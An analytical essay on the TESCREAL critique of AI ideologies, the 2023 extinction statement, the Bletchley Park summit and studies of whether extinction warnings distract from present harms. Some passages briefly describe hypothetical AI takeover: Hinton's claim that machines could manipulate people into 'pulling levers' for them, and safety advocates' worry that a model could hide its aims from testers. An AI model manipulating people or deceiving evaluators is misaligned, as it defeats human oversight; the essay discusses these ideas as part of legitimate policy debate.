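The history in the first premise is accurate for most of the ideologies in the acronym. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were active Extropians in the 1990s, long before LessWrong or longtermism existed.

The line of descent is weakest for effective altruism, which started with a focus on global poverty. Torres points out that Toby Ord, one of its founders, had already co-written an article with Bostrom defending transhumanism. However, effective altruism's case for buying malaria nets does not depend on transhumanism.

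Tracing TESCREAL ideas back to eugenics would not show that they are wrong, even if every link were correct. Modern statistics has the same origin. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced correlation, which researchers who test software for racial bias use routinely. An earlier version of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the DAIR page that introduces the paper, recommended an article on how eugenics shaped statistics. People read such an article to learn which assumptions to watch for, and they keep using statistics afterwards.

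*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post by an effective altruist on the movement's forum, applies Gebru and Torres's method of tracing ideas to their origins to the critics themselves. It traces their talk of utopias and apocalypses to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century. A view's origins don't show that it is false, so neither side's history refutes the other.

Critics can still use a movement's ancestry to decide where to look for problems, and the paper includes evidence found this way. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist whom Globaia quotes, described a system that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested for scoring people's expected value to the cause. Candidates gained points only for an IQ above 120, and those with an IQ of 100 lost points. People who worked on AI scored highest, and those who worked on poverty or climate change scored low.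 This is much better evidence of a harmful attitude than Huxley's career, because it concerns something a leading organisation in the movement tried.

Gebru also had an objection to transhumanism that does not depend on its connection to Huxley. At Stanford she argued that anyone who wants to enhance people must first say what a better person is, which ranks the people who already exist. Transhumanists reply that they would leave the choice to individuals, whereas the old eugenicists used force. Torres doubts that such choices would stay free for long. Gebru's objection is strong against selecting embryos for intelligence, where parents have to rank possible children, but has little force against wanting to live to 150.

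### People, money and motives

Some of the most useful evidence in the TESCREAL argument shows that people who believed in a coming superintelligence helped start the companies now trying to build it. Goertzel popularised the term "AGI", which he got from a former employee, Shane Legg. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit conference, and Thiel became an early investor in DeepMind. Sam Altman called Bostrom's book the "best thing" he had seen on AI risk.

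Torres goes further and says nobody can explain the race to superintelligence without all seven movements. Cosmism is a problem for this claim. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had not known what cosmism was until she read Goertzel's first book on AGI while working on the paper, and that he "wasn't super influential in my space". She had led an AI team at Google, and if she had never come across cosmism, it can't have had much influence on the people around her.

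The larger difficulty is that the argument gives too little weight to money. In the DAIR statement, Gebru and her co-authors had blamed the race towards larger models on the profit motive. A year later, her paper with Torres attributed it mainly to ideology. Both can be true, since founders may want a posthuman future while their investors want a return. But investors would keep funding larger models as long as they expected to profit, even if every founder lost interest in a posthuman future. Ideology explains a good deal about why DeepMind and OpenAI were founded, but much less about why Microsoft and Meta spend so much on AI.

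How common the beliefs are is unknown. Torres has written, without survey data, that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. A LessWrong commenter, also without survey data, put the figure at 5 to 10 percent of adults there and under 20 percent of technology workers.

### Doomers and accelerationists

Gebru and Torres deliberately made the acronym cover both Yudkowsky, who would bomb a data centre to stop superintelligence, and people like Andreessen, who want to speed AI up. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres said that "doomers" and accelerationists imagine the same future, in which people become digital, colonise space and never die, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. Gebru suggested that the acronym might need another letter or two for accelerationism.

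Torres later compared Yudkowsky with Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the online accelerationist movement. According to Torres, both men want machines or posthumans to spread through the galaxy, and both could accept the disappearance of biological humans if something better replaced them. The one important difference Torres sees is that Yudkowsky insists on solving alignment first, so that the machines share our values. Torres says that on a map of ideologies hung on a wall, the two men would look separate up close but would occupy the same spot when seen from across the room.

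Torres objects to the posthuman future itself, and so has reason to oppose both safety advocates and accelerationists. Häggström reports that Torres regards superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project. Torres expects that many alignment researchers would join the race to build it if they solved alignment tomorrow. Häggström had thought it absurd to group safety advocates with accelerationists, but reading Torres helped him understand the view better. He concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all at least claim to care about safety while racing ahead, and that until about 2022 safety advocates hardly dared to talk of slowing down, for fear of sounding like Luddites.

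The gap that Torres calls small matters a great deal, though, to anyone deciding what governments should do now. Two engineers may want the same bridge, but if one expects it to collapse, he has good reason to stop the other from opening it. Yudkowsky estimates that making superintelligence safe would take thirty years, which is a long time to reject an ally because of what he hopes for afterwards.

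Solana noticed that Gebru and Yudkowsky both want people to stop trying to build AGI. Gebru thinks a machine meant for every purpose is unsafe by design and already harms people, while Yudkowsky thinks it would be capable enough to kill everyone. Both think no one should build AGI with today's methods, and Andreessen disagrees.

Many people who worry about extinction also don't share this vision. Someone can fear that AI will kill her children without wanting to upload anyone's mind. Torres accepts this and now says that a TESCREAList must believe we ought to create posthumans, which excludes some effective altruists. Gebru may define the word differently. Torres's narrower definition is much easier to defend, but citing Bostrom on rogue AI isn't enough to meet it, so under that definition Gebru's post gave no grounds for including Bengio in the TESCREAL bundle.

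### Is building AGI itself the harm?

The paper's last step is its best, and it doesn't need the other four. It would hold even if no AI researcher had ever heard of transhumanism. A company that sells a drug has to say what the drug treats, and regulators can then check whether it works and what else it does. Nobody can do this for a product that is supposed to do any task. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which doesn't tell engineers what to test. Gebru and Torres say that engineers cannot "design appropriate tests" for such a system.

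Safety advocates agree with Gebru and Torres that current tests do not justify the companies' confidence. Gebru and Torres worry about too many possible uses, while safety advocates worry that a machine that hides its aims could fool the people testing it.

The record of AI ethics suggests that narrow systems often aren't safer. ProPublica reported bias in a court program that was about as well defined as software gets. But ProPublica could look for bias because the program made one kind of prediction, which journalists could compare with what defendants later did. A narrow purpose doesn't prevent harm, but it makes harm easier to find and to hold somebody responsible for. A regulator could get part of that advantage by approving a general model one use at a time.

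Gebru and Torres also argue that the pursuit of AGI diverts effort from useful research. The recent mathematical proofs count against this argument and against the similar complaint in "Stochastic Parrots". General models produced those proofs, so giving up such models would mean losing results like these, and Gebru and Torres would have to justify that loss to defend their alternative.

### The critics, and Torres's answers

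Hughes and Sennesh criticized the word from the left. Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a futurist think tank, and Sennesh is a neuroscience researcher at Vanderbilt University. In a 2023 Medium essay, they argued that critics had lumped very different philosophies into one toxic bundle and blamed a Silicon Valley elite for promoting it. They called this a conspiracy theory. They also thought the label excused lazy scholarship, and they wanted socialists to have their own hopeful view of technology instead of leaving the future to billionaires. They made the same case on a podcast, Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025).

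Gebru and Torres group people in an unflattering way, but they rely on published books, public donations and old mailing lists, and their argument doesn't require anyone to have plotted in secret, so "conspiracy theory" is the wrong name for it. A commenter on an effective altruism forum said much the same. The commenter thought including cosmism was a stretch, but that the other movements obviously overlapped and that all of the labels fitted Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

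Critics more often objected that the label was too blunt to be informative. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asked whether it "actually tell[s] us anything". Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* compares it to the joke that everyone from Aberdeen is mean with money. Torres replied that the paper never treated the seven communities as identical, and that some effective altruists are not longtermists. This is true of the paper, but people on Twitter used the word less carefully.

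Torres later posted a long defence of the acronym on LessWrong, written for sceptics. One commenter asked why Torres didn't simply say "posthumanists", a word whose meaning people can work out for themselves. Torres answered that "posthumanism" already means something different in universities, but admitted that TESCREAL was a strange word that needed explaining. Another commenter suggested "technological posthumanism", which would have solved both problems. Torres likes the acronym partly because it records where the ideas came from. A plainer name would not do that, though only readers who already know the history would notice the loss.

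Other commenters were angrier. Torres had conceded that people were not entirely wrong to hear the word as a term of abuse, since Gebru and Torres had introduced it for people they considered racist, sexist and dangerous. One commenter replied that this made the word an accusation, and that the article gave plenty of sources for the movements' beliefs about space and immortality but none for the charge of racism. The evidence for that charge is in the paper and in Torres's earlier essays. But the commenter described the problem with the word well. Anyone who uses it calls a person both a believer in space colonies and a eugenicist, and leaves that person to disprove both.

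Häggström describes much of the paper as "grievance archaeology". He also accuses Gebru and Torres of a "malicious cut" in a quotation from Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, who had ranked the threat of machines replacing us above bias and discrimination. According to Häggström, the paper left out Hinton's last 14 words, which say that bias and discrimination are "happening now and need to be confronted urgently". If so, the cut made Hinton seem to dismiss present harms that he had called urgent. His ranking is the same in the full quotation, and an ethics researcher could still have objected to it.

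Häggström sometimes explains his opponents' views instead of answering them. He suggests that Gebru, Torres and others resist the idea of extinction because they see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and a machine that kills everyone doesn't fit that view. He labels this as speculation, but he dislikes the same approach in the paper, and it has the same weakness here, because people can hold a correct belief for bad reasons.

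### One tag for many opponents

"TESCREAL" takes up eight characters and works as a hashtag, while the seven names it stands for take up 105 with commas, more than a third of a standard Twitter post. A critic could put the word next to someone's name without explaining it and leave readers to look it up. A reader who had not known the word replied to the copy of Gebru's thread on Mastodon, a rival network, with a link to an explanation and called the term a "super handy way to sum up the Silicon Valley tech elite".

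The word was handy because it left so much out. Gebru's thread opened with Bengio's name and went straight on to an email by Bostrom, whom Bengio had cited on a different subject. One reader asked whether "Prof. Bengio" had repudiated the statement since 1996, apparently thinking he had written the email. Another wrote that it was no wonder "they" did not care about AI bias. Within a few replies, people were holding Bengio responsible for Bostrom's views on race.

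Press coverage also dropped qualifications. The article in People of Color in Tech repeated Nick Beckstead's claim about saving lives in rich countries without his condition that other things be equal. It also defined longtermism as the view that present lives are "unimportant" compared with humanity's future. Critics draw that conclusion from longtermism, but most longtermists do not describe their view that way.

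The jokes did not help the critics either. Once Andreessen and some anonymous accounts had put the word in their profiles, it was partly a badge for people who enjoyed being disliked by Gebru's followers. Safety researchers who shared some of Gebru's worries about the companies had no use for such a badge. They could accept a label that stood for eugenics, or protest and look evasive, since Torres held that people's dislike of the word "doesn't change the fact" that it described them. Neither choice led to a conversation about testing AI systems, on which the two sides might have agreed.

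### After 2024

The word has since spread to books and universities. Torres wrote a 16,000-word entry on it for the Oxford Research Encyclopedia. In April 2025 Data & Society brought Gebru and Torres together with Anita Say Chan, whose book *Predatory Data* compares the record-keeping and prediction methods of past eugenicists with those of today's technology companies. Some authors make much the same case in their own terms. Chan uses "techno-eugenics", and the astrophysicist Adam Becker, who reached similar conclusions before reading Gebru and Torres, writes about an "ideology of technological salvation".

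The meaning of TESCREAL has stretched. *Professional Philosophy in the Age of Neoreaction*, a philosophy post on the blog its her factory, uses the word for "neoreaction that leans analytic", meaning far-right thought in the style of English-speaking philosophy departments. Torres's definition would exclude a reactionary with no interest in posthumans but might include a left-wing transhumanist such as Hughes.

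## The extinction statement and the quarrel over priorities, May to November 2023

Gebru and Torres were tracing the fear of superintelligence to a handful of futurist movements. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who had not come out of any of them, took up the same fear. He had spent his career on neural networks, the method behind modern AI, and had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun.

### Hinton and Gebru

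The New York Times reported on 1 May that Hinton had left Google after a decade there. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

Ethics researchers were annoyed before Hinton said anything about Gebru. In a post that Thalen reproduced in *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, Whittaker wrote that she did not dispute that AI posed risks, but was "ceaselessly annoyed by the pattern". She wrote that women including Gebru, Mitchell and herself had raised the alarm years earlier and had been pushed out for it.

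On 2 May, Jake Tapper of CNN (2023) asked Hinton whether he wished he had stood behind whistleblowers such as Gebru, whom Tapper took for a man. Hinton corrected him and said the whistleblowers' concerns were "rather different" from his own. He thought it was easier to speak out after leaving a company. He added that the whistleblowers' concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

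Mitchell told the Associated Press the next day that she was upset Hinton had not spoken up during his years of influence at Google, especially after Gebru's exit. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes her calling it "a privilege" to skip over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography and worry about something further off. Whittaker was harsher in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, describing Hinton's interviews as an "autumn-years redemption tour" and saying that people who kept quiet while Google punished critics had tacitly endorsed the punishment. She heard his CNN remark as a rich man with investments in AI companies saying "Those aren't existential to me".

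Hinton used "existential" as safety advocates did, to describe threats to the whole species, while Whittaker used it as ethics researchers did, to describe threats to particular people. Hinton could have avoided some of the anger by saying "extinction", but not all of it, because he had also passed over Tapper's question about whether he should have supported Gebru.

He answered that question in August. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) reports that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and decided not to comment on her firing because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. That is a reasonable ground for not taking sides on whether she resigned. He could still have asked Google why it blocked her paper, and Google would have found it hard to ignore him.

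When asked whether he stood by his ranking, Hinton said that machines replacing us as the "apex intelligence" was the more serious threat to humanity, but that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention. Häggström later accused Gebru and Torres of truncating this answer. The two claims are consistent, since a smaller danger can be the more urgent one. But Hinton did not say how governments should divide their time between the two dangers, which was what his critics cared about.

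Whittaker's point about Hinton's investments is weaker than it sounds. Those investments included Cohere, whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the Associated Press that talk of models launching an "extinction-level event" was harmful to practical policy work. Gomez apparently did not think such warnings helped his company.

### Twenty-two words

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the extinction statement. The statement read, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

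More than 350 people had signed the statement, this time including the heads of the leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates and Microsoft's chief technology officer signed too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which kept out fakes like the Xi Jinping signature on the earlier letter.

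Some signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* are hard to place in either camp. They include the climate campaigner Bill McKibben; the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*; and Marian Croak, whom Google put in charge of its responsible-AI work after it forced Gebru out.

The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted a text that experts could sign even if they disagreed about how AI might become dangerous or what to do about it. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," he told Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. He thought many AI researchers wrongly believed that only a handful of their colleagues were worried, because others shared their worries only in private. He called the statement a "coming-out". A short introduction above the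 statement acknowledged that AI posed many "important and urgent risks".

The statement's brevity worked as Hendrycks intended, but it also let people sign who understood it very differently. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, signed and then explained two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) that he did not think AI would drive humanity extinct. He had read the sentence as putting AI among the risks worth taking seriously. He expected people to see new dangers coming well before any machine could act on them, and concluded, "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements." The list of signatories is therefore good evidence that worry about AI was respectable among experts, but weaker evidence of how many expected extinction.

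The statement also committed nobody to anything. The next day, Narayanan, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the programmer Jeremy Howard published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They pointed out that a pandemic was still going on, that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an immediate threat, and that the statement left out climate change. They argued that the executives should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments if they believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

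Hendrycks's organisation answered in its newsletter the following week, comparing AI development to overfishing, where everyone would gain if all held back but each gains by carrying on. If one laboratory closed its data centres, its competitors would continue without it. This explains how an executive could sincerely fear the technology and keep building it. But an executive who did not fear it would also keep building, so we cannot tell from the behaviour which kind of executive signed.

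### Bryson, Bender and Whittaker

Bender replied on Twitter the day the statement came out. Her post, which Goudarzi (2023) quotes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said that "AI bros" scream "Look a monster!" to draw attention away from data theft, energy use, bias and the pollution of the information ecosystem. Her advice was to "make like Scooby-Doo and remove their mask".

Joanna Bryson, who teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, commented on the letter's timing. Her post of 31 May begins, "The letter was published to coincide with". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) used the same words about a meeting of the Trade and Technology Council in Sweden, where American and European officials were due to discuss AI. Häggström cites Bryson's post among the "conspiracy theories" that people raise safety concerns expressly to distract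 from the real issues. But campaigners usually publish when officials are about to discuss their subject, so the timing doesn't require a conspiracy. If the center chose the date for that reason, it wanted to influence regulation, an aim it had never hidden, and the choice would not show whether the signatories believed what they signed.

Whittaker made the best-known criticism in The Atlantic on 2 June. She told Wong (2023), in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was "being used to hijack attention" from the problem that regulation needed to solve. She was claiming that the risk is imaginary, that somebody is using it, and that it takes attention from other things. These accusations need separate answers because any of them could be true without the others. A company could exploit a real danger, for example, and sincere warnings about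 an imaginary one could still distract people.

### Is the risk imaginary?

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had answered Hinton in mid-May by warning against "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science". Whittaker gave more specific reasons. She saw no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", and said people could still unplug the servers. She told Wong that newer models had more data and parameters but no "fundamental step changes" in how they worked.

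The argument for the risk requires only a very capable machine with badly chosen goals, not a conscious one. Hinton had replied to the idea of unplugging such a machine before Whittaker raised it. At a conference on 3 May, he said that these machines would have learned to manipulate people from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. Even if they could not pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". He had also said on CNN that there are few examples of something more intelligent being controlled by something less intelligent. These points make unplugging look less reliable than Whittaker suggested, but Hinton had not explained why a machine would try to take over. Bostrom and Russell had addressed that question in their books with an argument about goals.

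Whittaker's view of the technology has held up as poorly as the claim that language models are parrots, and for the same reason. The journalist who printed her remark has since changed his tone. The subtitle of *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) describes the industry's apocalyptic voices as "harder to dismiss". None of this proves AI will escape control, but "ghost story" was a poor description of a forecast about machines that companies were spending billions of dollars to build.

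### What the companies wanted

Bender told Wong that talk of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful". Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, called the statement "really sophisticated PR". Whittaker thought the executives wanted to persuade governments to set up a new AI agency that they could then "shape, hollow out, and effectively sabotage", which would be more valuable to them than publicity.

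The best evidence for this concerns OpenAI. On 16 May Altman told a Senate panel that government intervention would be "critical", and supported licences for the makers of the most advanced models. Days later he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if the European Union's AI Act proved too strict. After a backlash he tweeted that the company had no plans to leave. The European Parliament's draft would have made companies publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data, close to what the DAIR statement had demanded. Bender said, "It sounds like some of the actual, sensible regulation is threatening the business model."

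In June, TIME obtained documents showing that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the same law. It had argued that GPT-3, its model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. So OpenAI publicly welcomed rules for powerful future models while resisting rules for the products it was selling. Licences could also have protected it from smaller competitors. Wong compares the AI companies to the tobacco industry, which has a precedent for this. Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that put American cigarettes under federal regulation, and its rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

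This is good evidence that OpenAI tried to steer regulation in its own favour, but not that Altman invented the danger. As Wong acknowledges, Altman was writing about it before OpenAI existed. Other signatories had no company to protect. Bengio had never taken a job with a technology giant, and he told Wong that with an existential risk "we may have one chance, and that's it". Hendrycks said the executives' signatures could be a sign of real concern, and in the same interview he attacked their companies for putting AI development ahead of safety. He wanted the public to end their arms race, which a public relations campaign for those companies would be unlikely to ask for.

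Critics have continued to make the accusation about motives since the statement. *The AGI Mythology*, published by the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, argues that companies' constant promises of human-level AI skew the debate about what AI is doing to society. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on what any executive privately believes. A company can benefit from a sincere warning, and legislators have good reason to be wary of its advice on the details of a law even if the warning is correct.

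### Nature's editorial

Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic bias, put the distraction argument most clearly in Wong's article. She said that the "sci-fi narrative" drew people away from "tractable areas that we could start working on today". Wong adds that harms from algorithms are easier to ignore because they fall mainly on marginalised people, whereas the collapse of civilisation would hurt the privileged too. On CNN, Hinton had found hope in the fact that a takeover would threaten everybody, because he thought this might lead even China and the United States to agree to prevent it. Both can be right. It is easier to get powerful people to act on a danger they share, and someone who studies harms that fall mainly on others might resent that danger for this reason.

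In late June the journal Nature took the critics' side in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It ended by contrasting "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with "serious discussion about actual risks". The word "actual" implies that existential risks are imaginary, but the editorial showed only that present harms deserve attention, which Hinton and Hendrycks had both said.

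Huw Price and Matthew Connelly replied the next month in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). Price is a philosopher who helped to run the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Connelly was its director. They found it absurd to suppose that people cannot worry about two things at once. Their main argument was that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it. Hospitals, for example, give heart tests to many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one person with a failing heart is much worse than wasting a test.

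Price and Connelly compared Nature to the managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had warned that the rubber seals in its boosters might fail in the cold, but the managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, while the agency's engineers estimated the chance at about one in 100. Price and Connelly suggested that the upper limit on risk from AI should be closer to that of commercial flights, roughly one serious accident in ten million.

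Their argument defeats the claim that people should stop discussing the risk, since Nature could not have known that the chance was anywhere near that low. It is less helpful for deciding how much attention the risk should get. The engineers had designed the part they were worried about and knew how it behaved in the cold, whereas nobody had yet built a superintelligent machine. Price and Connelly admit that AI experts are less directly connected to the danger than the engineers were.

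The Center for AI Safety tried to ease the quarrel by supporting its critics' policies. In its June newsletter, it backed proposals from the AI Now Institute to make developers legally liable for harm and to let a human override a machine's decision, and argued that both would also help against future dangers. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME in August, Brauner and Chan (2023) made a similar case for discussing both present and future harms. An ethics researcher could reply that endorsing a policy takes little effort, and that the center had not mentioned liability in its widely publicized one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Later that year, researchers began to study whether the attention to that statement had reduced attention to present harms.

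### The summit at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, retweeted the extinction statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". On 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. In a speech a week before the summit opened, he read the statement aloud but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its subject was "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. The British government chose to concentrate on the risk of people using such models for biological or cyber attacks and the risk of people losing control of the models. It said that it did not want to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, but that other international bodies and each country's own institutions were better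 placed to handle them. This was not very reassuring in Britain's case, because the government had decided in March not to propose a new AI law and to leave AI to existing regulators.

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit a "missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data organised the letter, and the signatories included Amnesty International and the main federation of American trade unions. They objected that the government had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI while inviting the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people, for example when an algorithm got them fired or denied them a loan because of their postcode.

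The letter was right about the unions and about most of the people such systems affect, but some of the ethics camp did attend, including the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. The first day also had a session on how frontier AI might worsen bias, crime, inequality and election interference. Gomez of Cohere, who also attended, repeated his objection that week. According to *AI doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger it already poses*, he thought a focus on doomsday played down immediate risks such as large-scale misinformation.

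Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, took up the disputed word in a speech in London on the opening day. She described an older man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Whittaker had made the same argument in reply to Hinton six months earlier.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union. They affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing issues that included human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy. They also warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not mention extinction. The text included the ethics researchers' concerns, but most of the new commitments addressed those of the safety advocates. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks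 and to support an international research network on them. Britain set up an institute to test advanced models, and Bengio agreed to lead an international report on the science of frontier AI.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* notes that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 summit in Paris, and supports the shift for now because resources are limited and other risks are more urgent.

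## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023, Raji, Whittaker and the editors of Nature said that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, but they offered no measurements. Their argument combines several claims. The public might worry less about bias or fraud after hearing about extinction. Journalists might write less about such harms, funders might pay fewer people to study them, and legislators might put off dealing with them. Roytburg and Miller call the feared result "deferred justice", because fairness is postponed until someone has dealt with a danger that may never arrive. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a survey of public opinion is little evidence of how foundations spend their money.

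### Two models of attention

Häggström describes two ways attention to one field could affect the other. In the zero-sum model, society has a fixed amount of attention for the effects of AI, so present harms lose whatever attention extinction gains. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 10 on extinction and 90 on present harms. If they raise the number on extinction to 40, they have room for only 60 on present harms, a third fewer than before.

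In the spillover model, alarm about extinction makes editors more interested in AI's dangers generally. They now publish 200 articles a month, 40 on extinction and 160 on present harms. Coverage of present harms has grown by more than three-quarters, although its share has fallen from 90 to 80 percent. Someone who looked only at shares would wrongly conclude that extinction had crowded out present harms. Coverage of present harms grows whenever the total number of articles rises by more than the number on extinction.

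Whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harms probably depends on the institution. An editor can run more stories about AI and fewer about football, but a committee with one afternoon for AI has to choose between extinction and present harms. In Noema magazine in 2023, Blake Richards and three other researchers gave a reason to expect a trade-off: people and institutions have limited attention, and they copy each other in deciding where to direct it. That is true, but the extra attention to extinction could still come at the expense of subjects unrelated to AI.

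### What people worry about after reading about extinction

The claim about public opinion is the easiest to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

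In each experiment, one group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

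Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study asked whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so the second study asked about impact and about likelihood within ten years separately. The third asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for some to look true by chance, and an asterisk marks the effects that were still statistically significant after they corrected for this.

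| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
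| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of these numbers are evidence against the distraction argument. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and, in the first study, more capable of causing immediate harm too. In the third study, every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The awkward result is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after correction (P = 0.051). Participants in that study also rated immediate harms as somewhat more likely. If both changes were real, readers became less troubled by the harms even as they came to think them more likely. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) warns of this kind of resignation, in which people accept present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse.

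The third study found a small rise instead of a fall. The published figures imply a 95 percent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. Chance is the most likely explanation for the different results. But half the people in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American, so people in the two countries may also have reacted differently.

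The paper's title claims a little more than its data support. Five headlines changed people's view of extinction by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so any side effect on their other worries would be hard to detect. Years of coverage might have a larger effect. Ratings also let people avoid choosing between the two dangers, since someone can rate both equally high and then sign only one petition. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings and petition signatures in their first two studies, but the main article reports the ratings.

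In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made the more careful claim that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. She is unlikely to have been trying to help the safety camp, since she called its scenario "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper on X.

Friedrich had already tried a much smaller experiment in *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*, a four-week project for an AI governance course in October 2023. He asked 82 students about both kinds of risk and varied which came first. His summary, *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI*, reports that students who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about biased AI, with a correlation of 0.28. Students who were asked about safety first were more supportive of policies against bias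 (β = 0.23), but asking about bias first made no significant difference to support for safety.

With 82 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. Friedrich also made six comparisons, testing three attitudes in two directions, which gives about a one in four chance of at least one false positive. His experiment is a reason to doubt that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about bias, but not much of a reason to think it makes them worry more.

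Talk of extinction may not interest people enough to distract them from present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction came last in every demographic group. Campaigners who want to slow AI down therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

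### News coverage

This evidence doesn't cover what journalists, funders or regulators do, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out about Hoes and Gilardi's result. To study news coverage, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites for *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. The articles covered the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

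Coverage of AI rose tenfold after the launch, and the share of articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Two researchers read 400 sentences containing such language. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar. Mentions of specific dangers such as fraud seem to account for much of the increase. The share describing vague threats from AI also roughly doubled, and some of those may have been about extinction.

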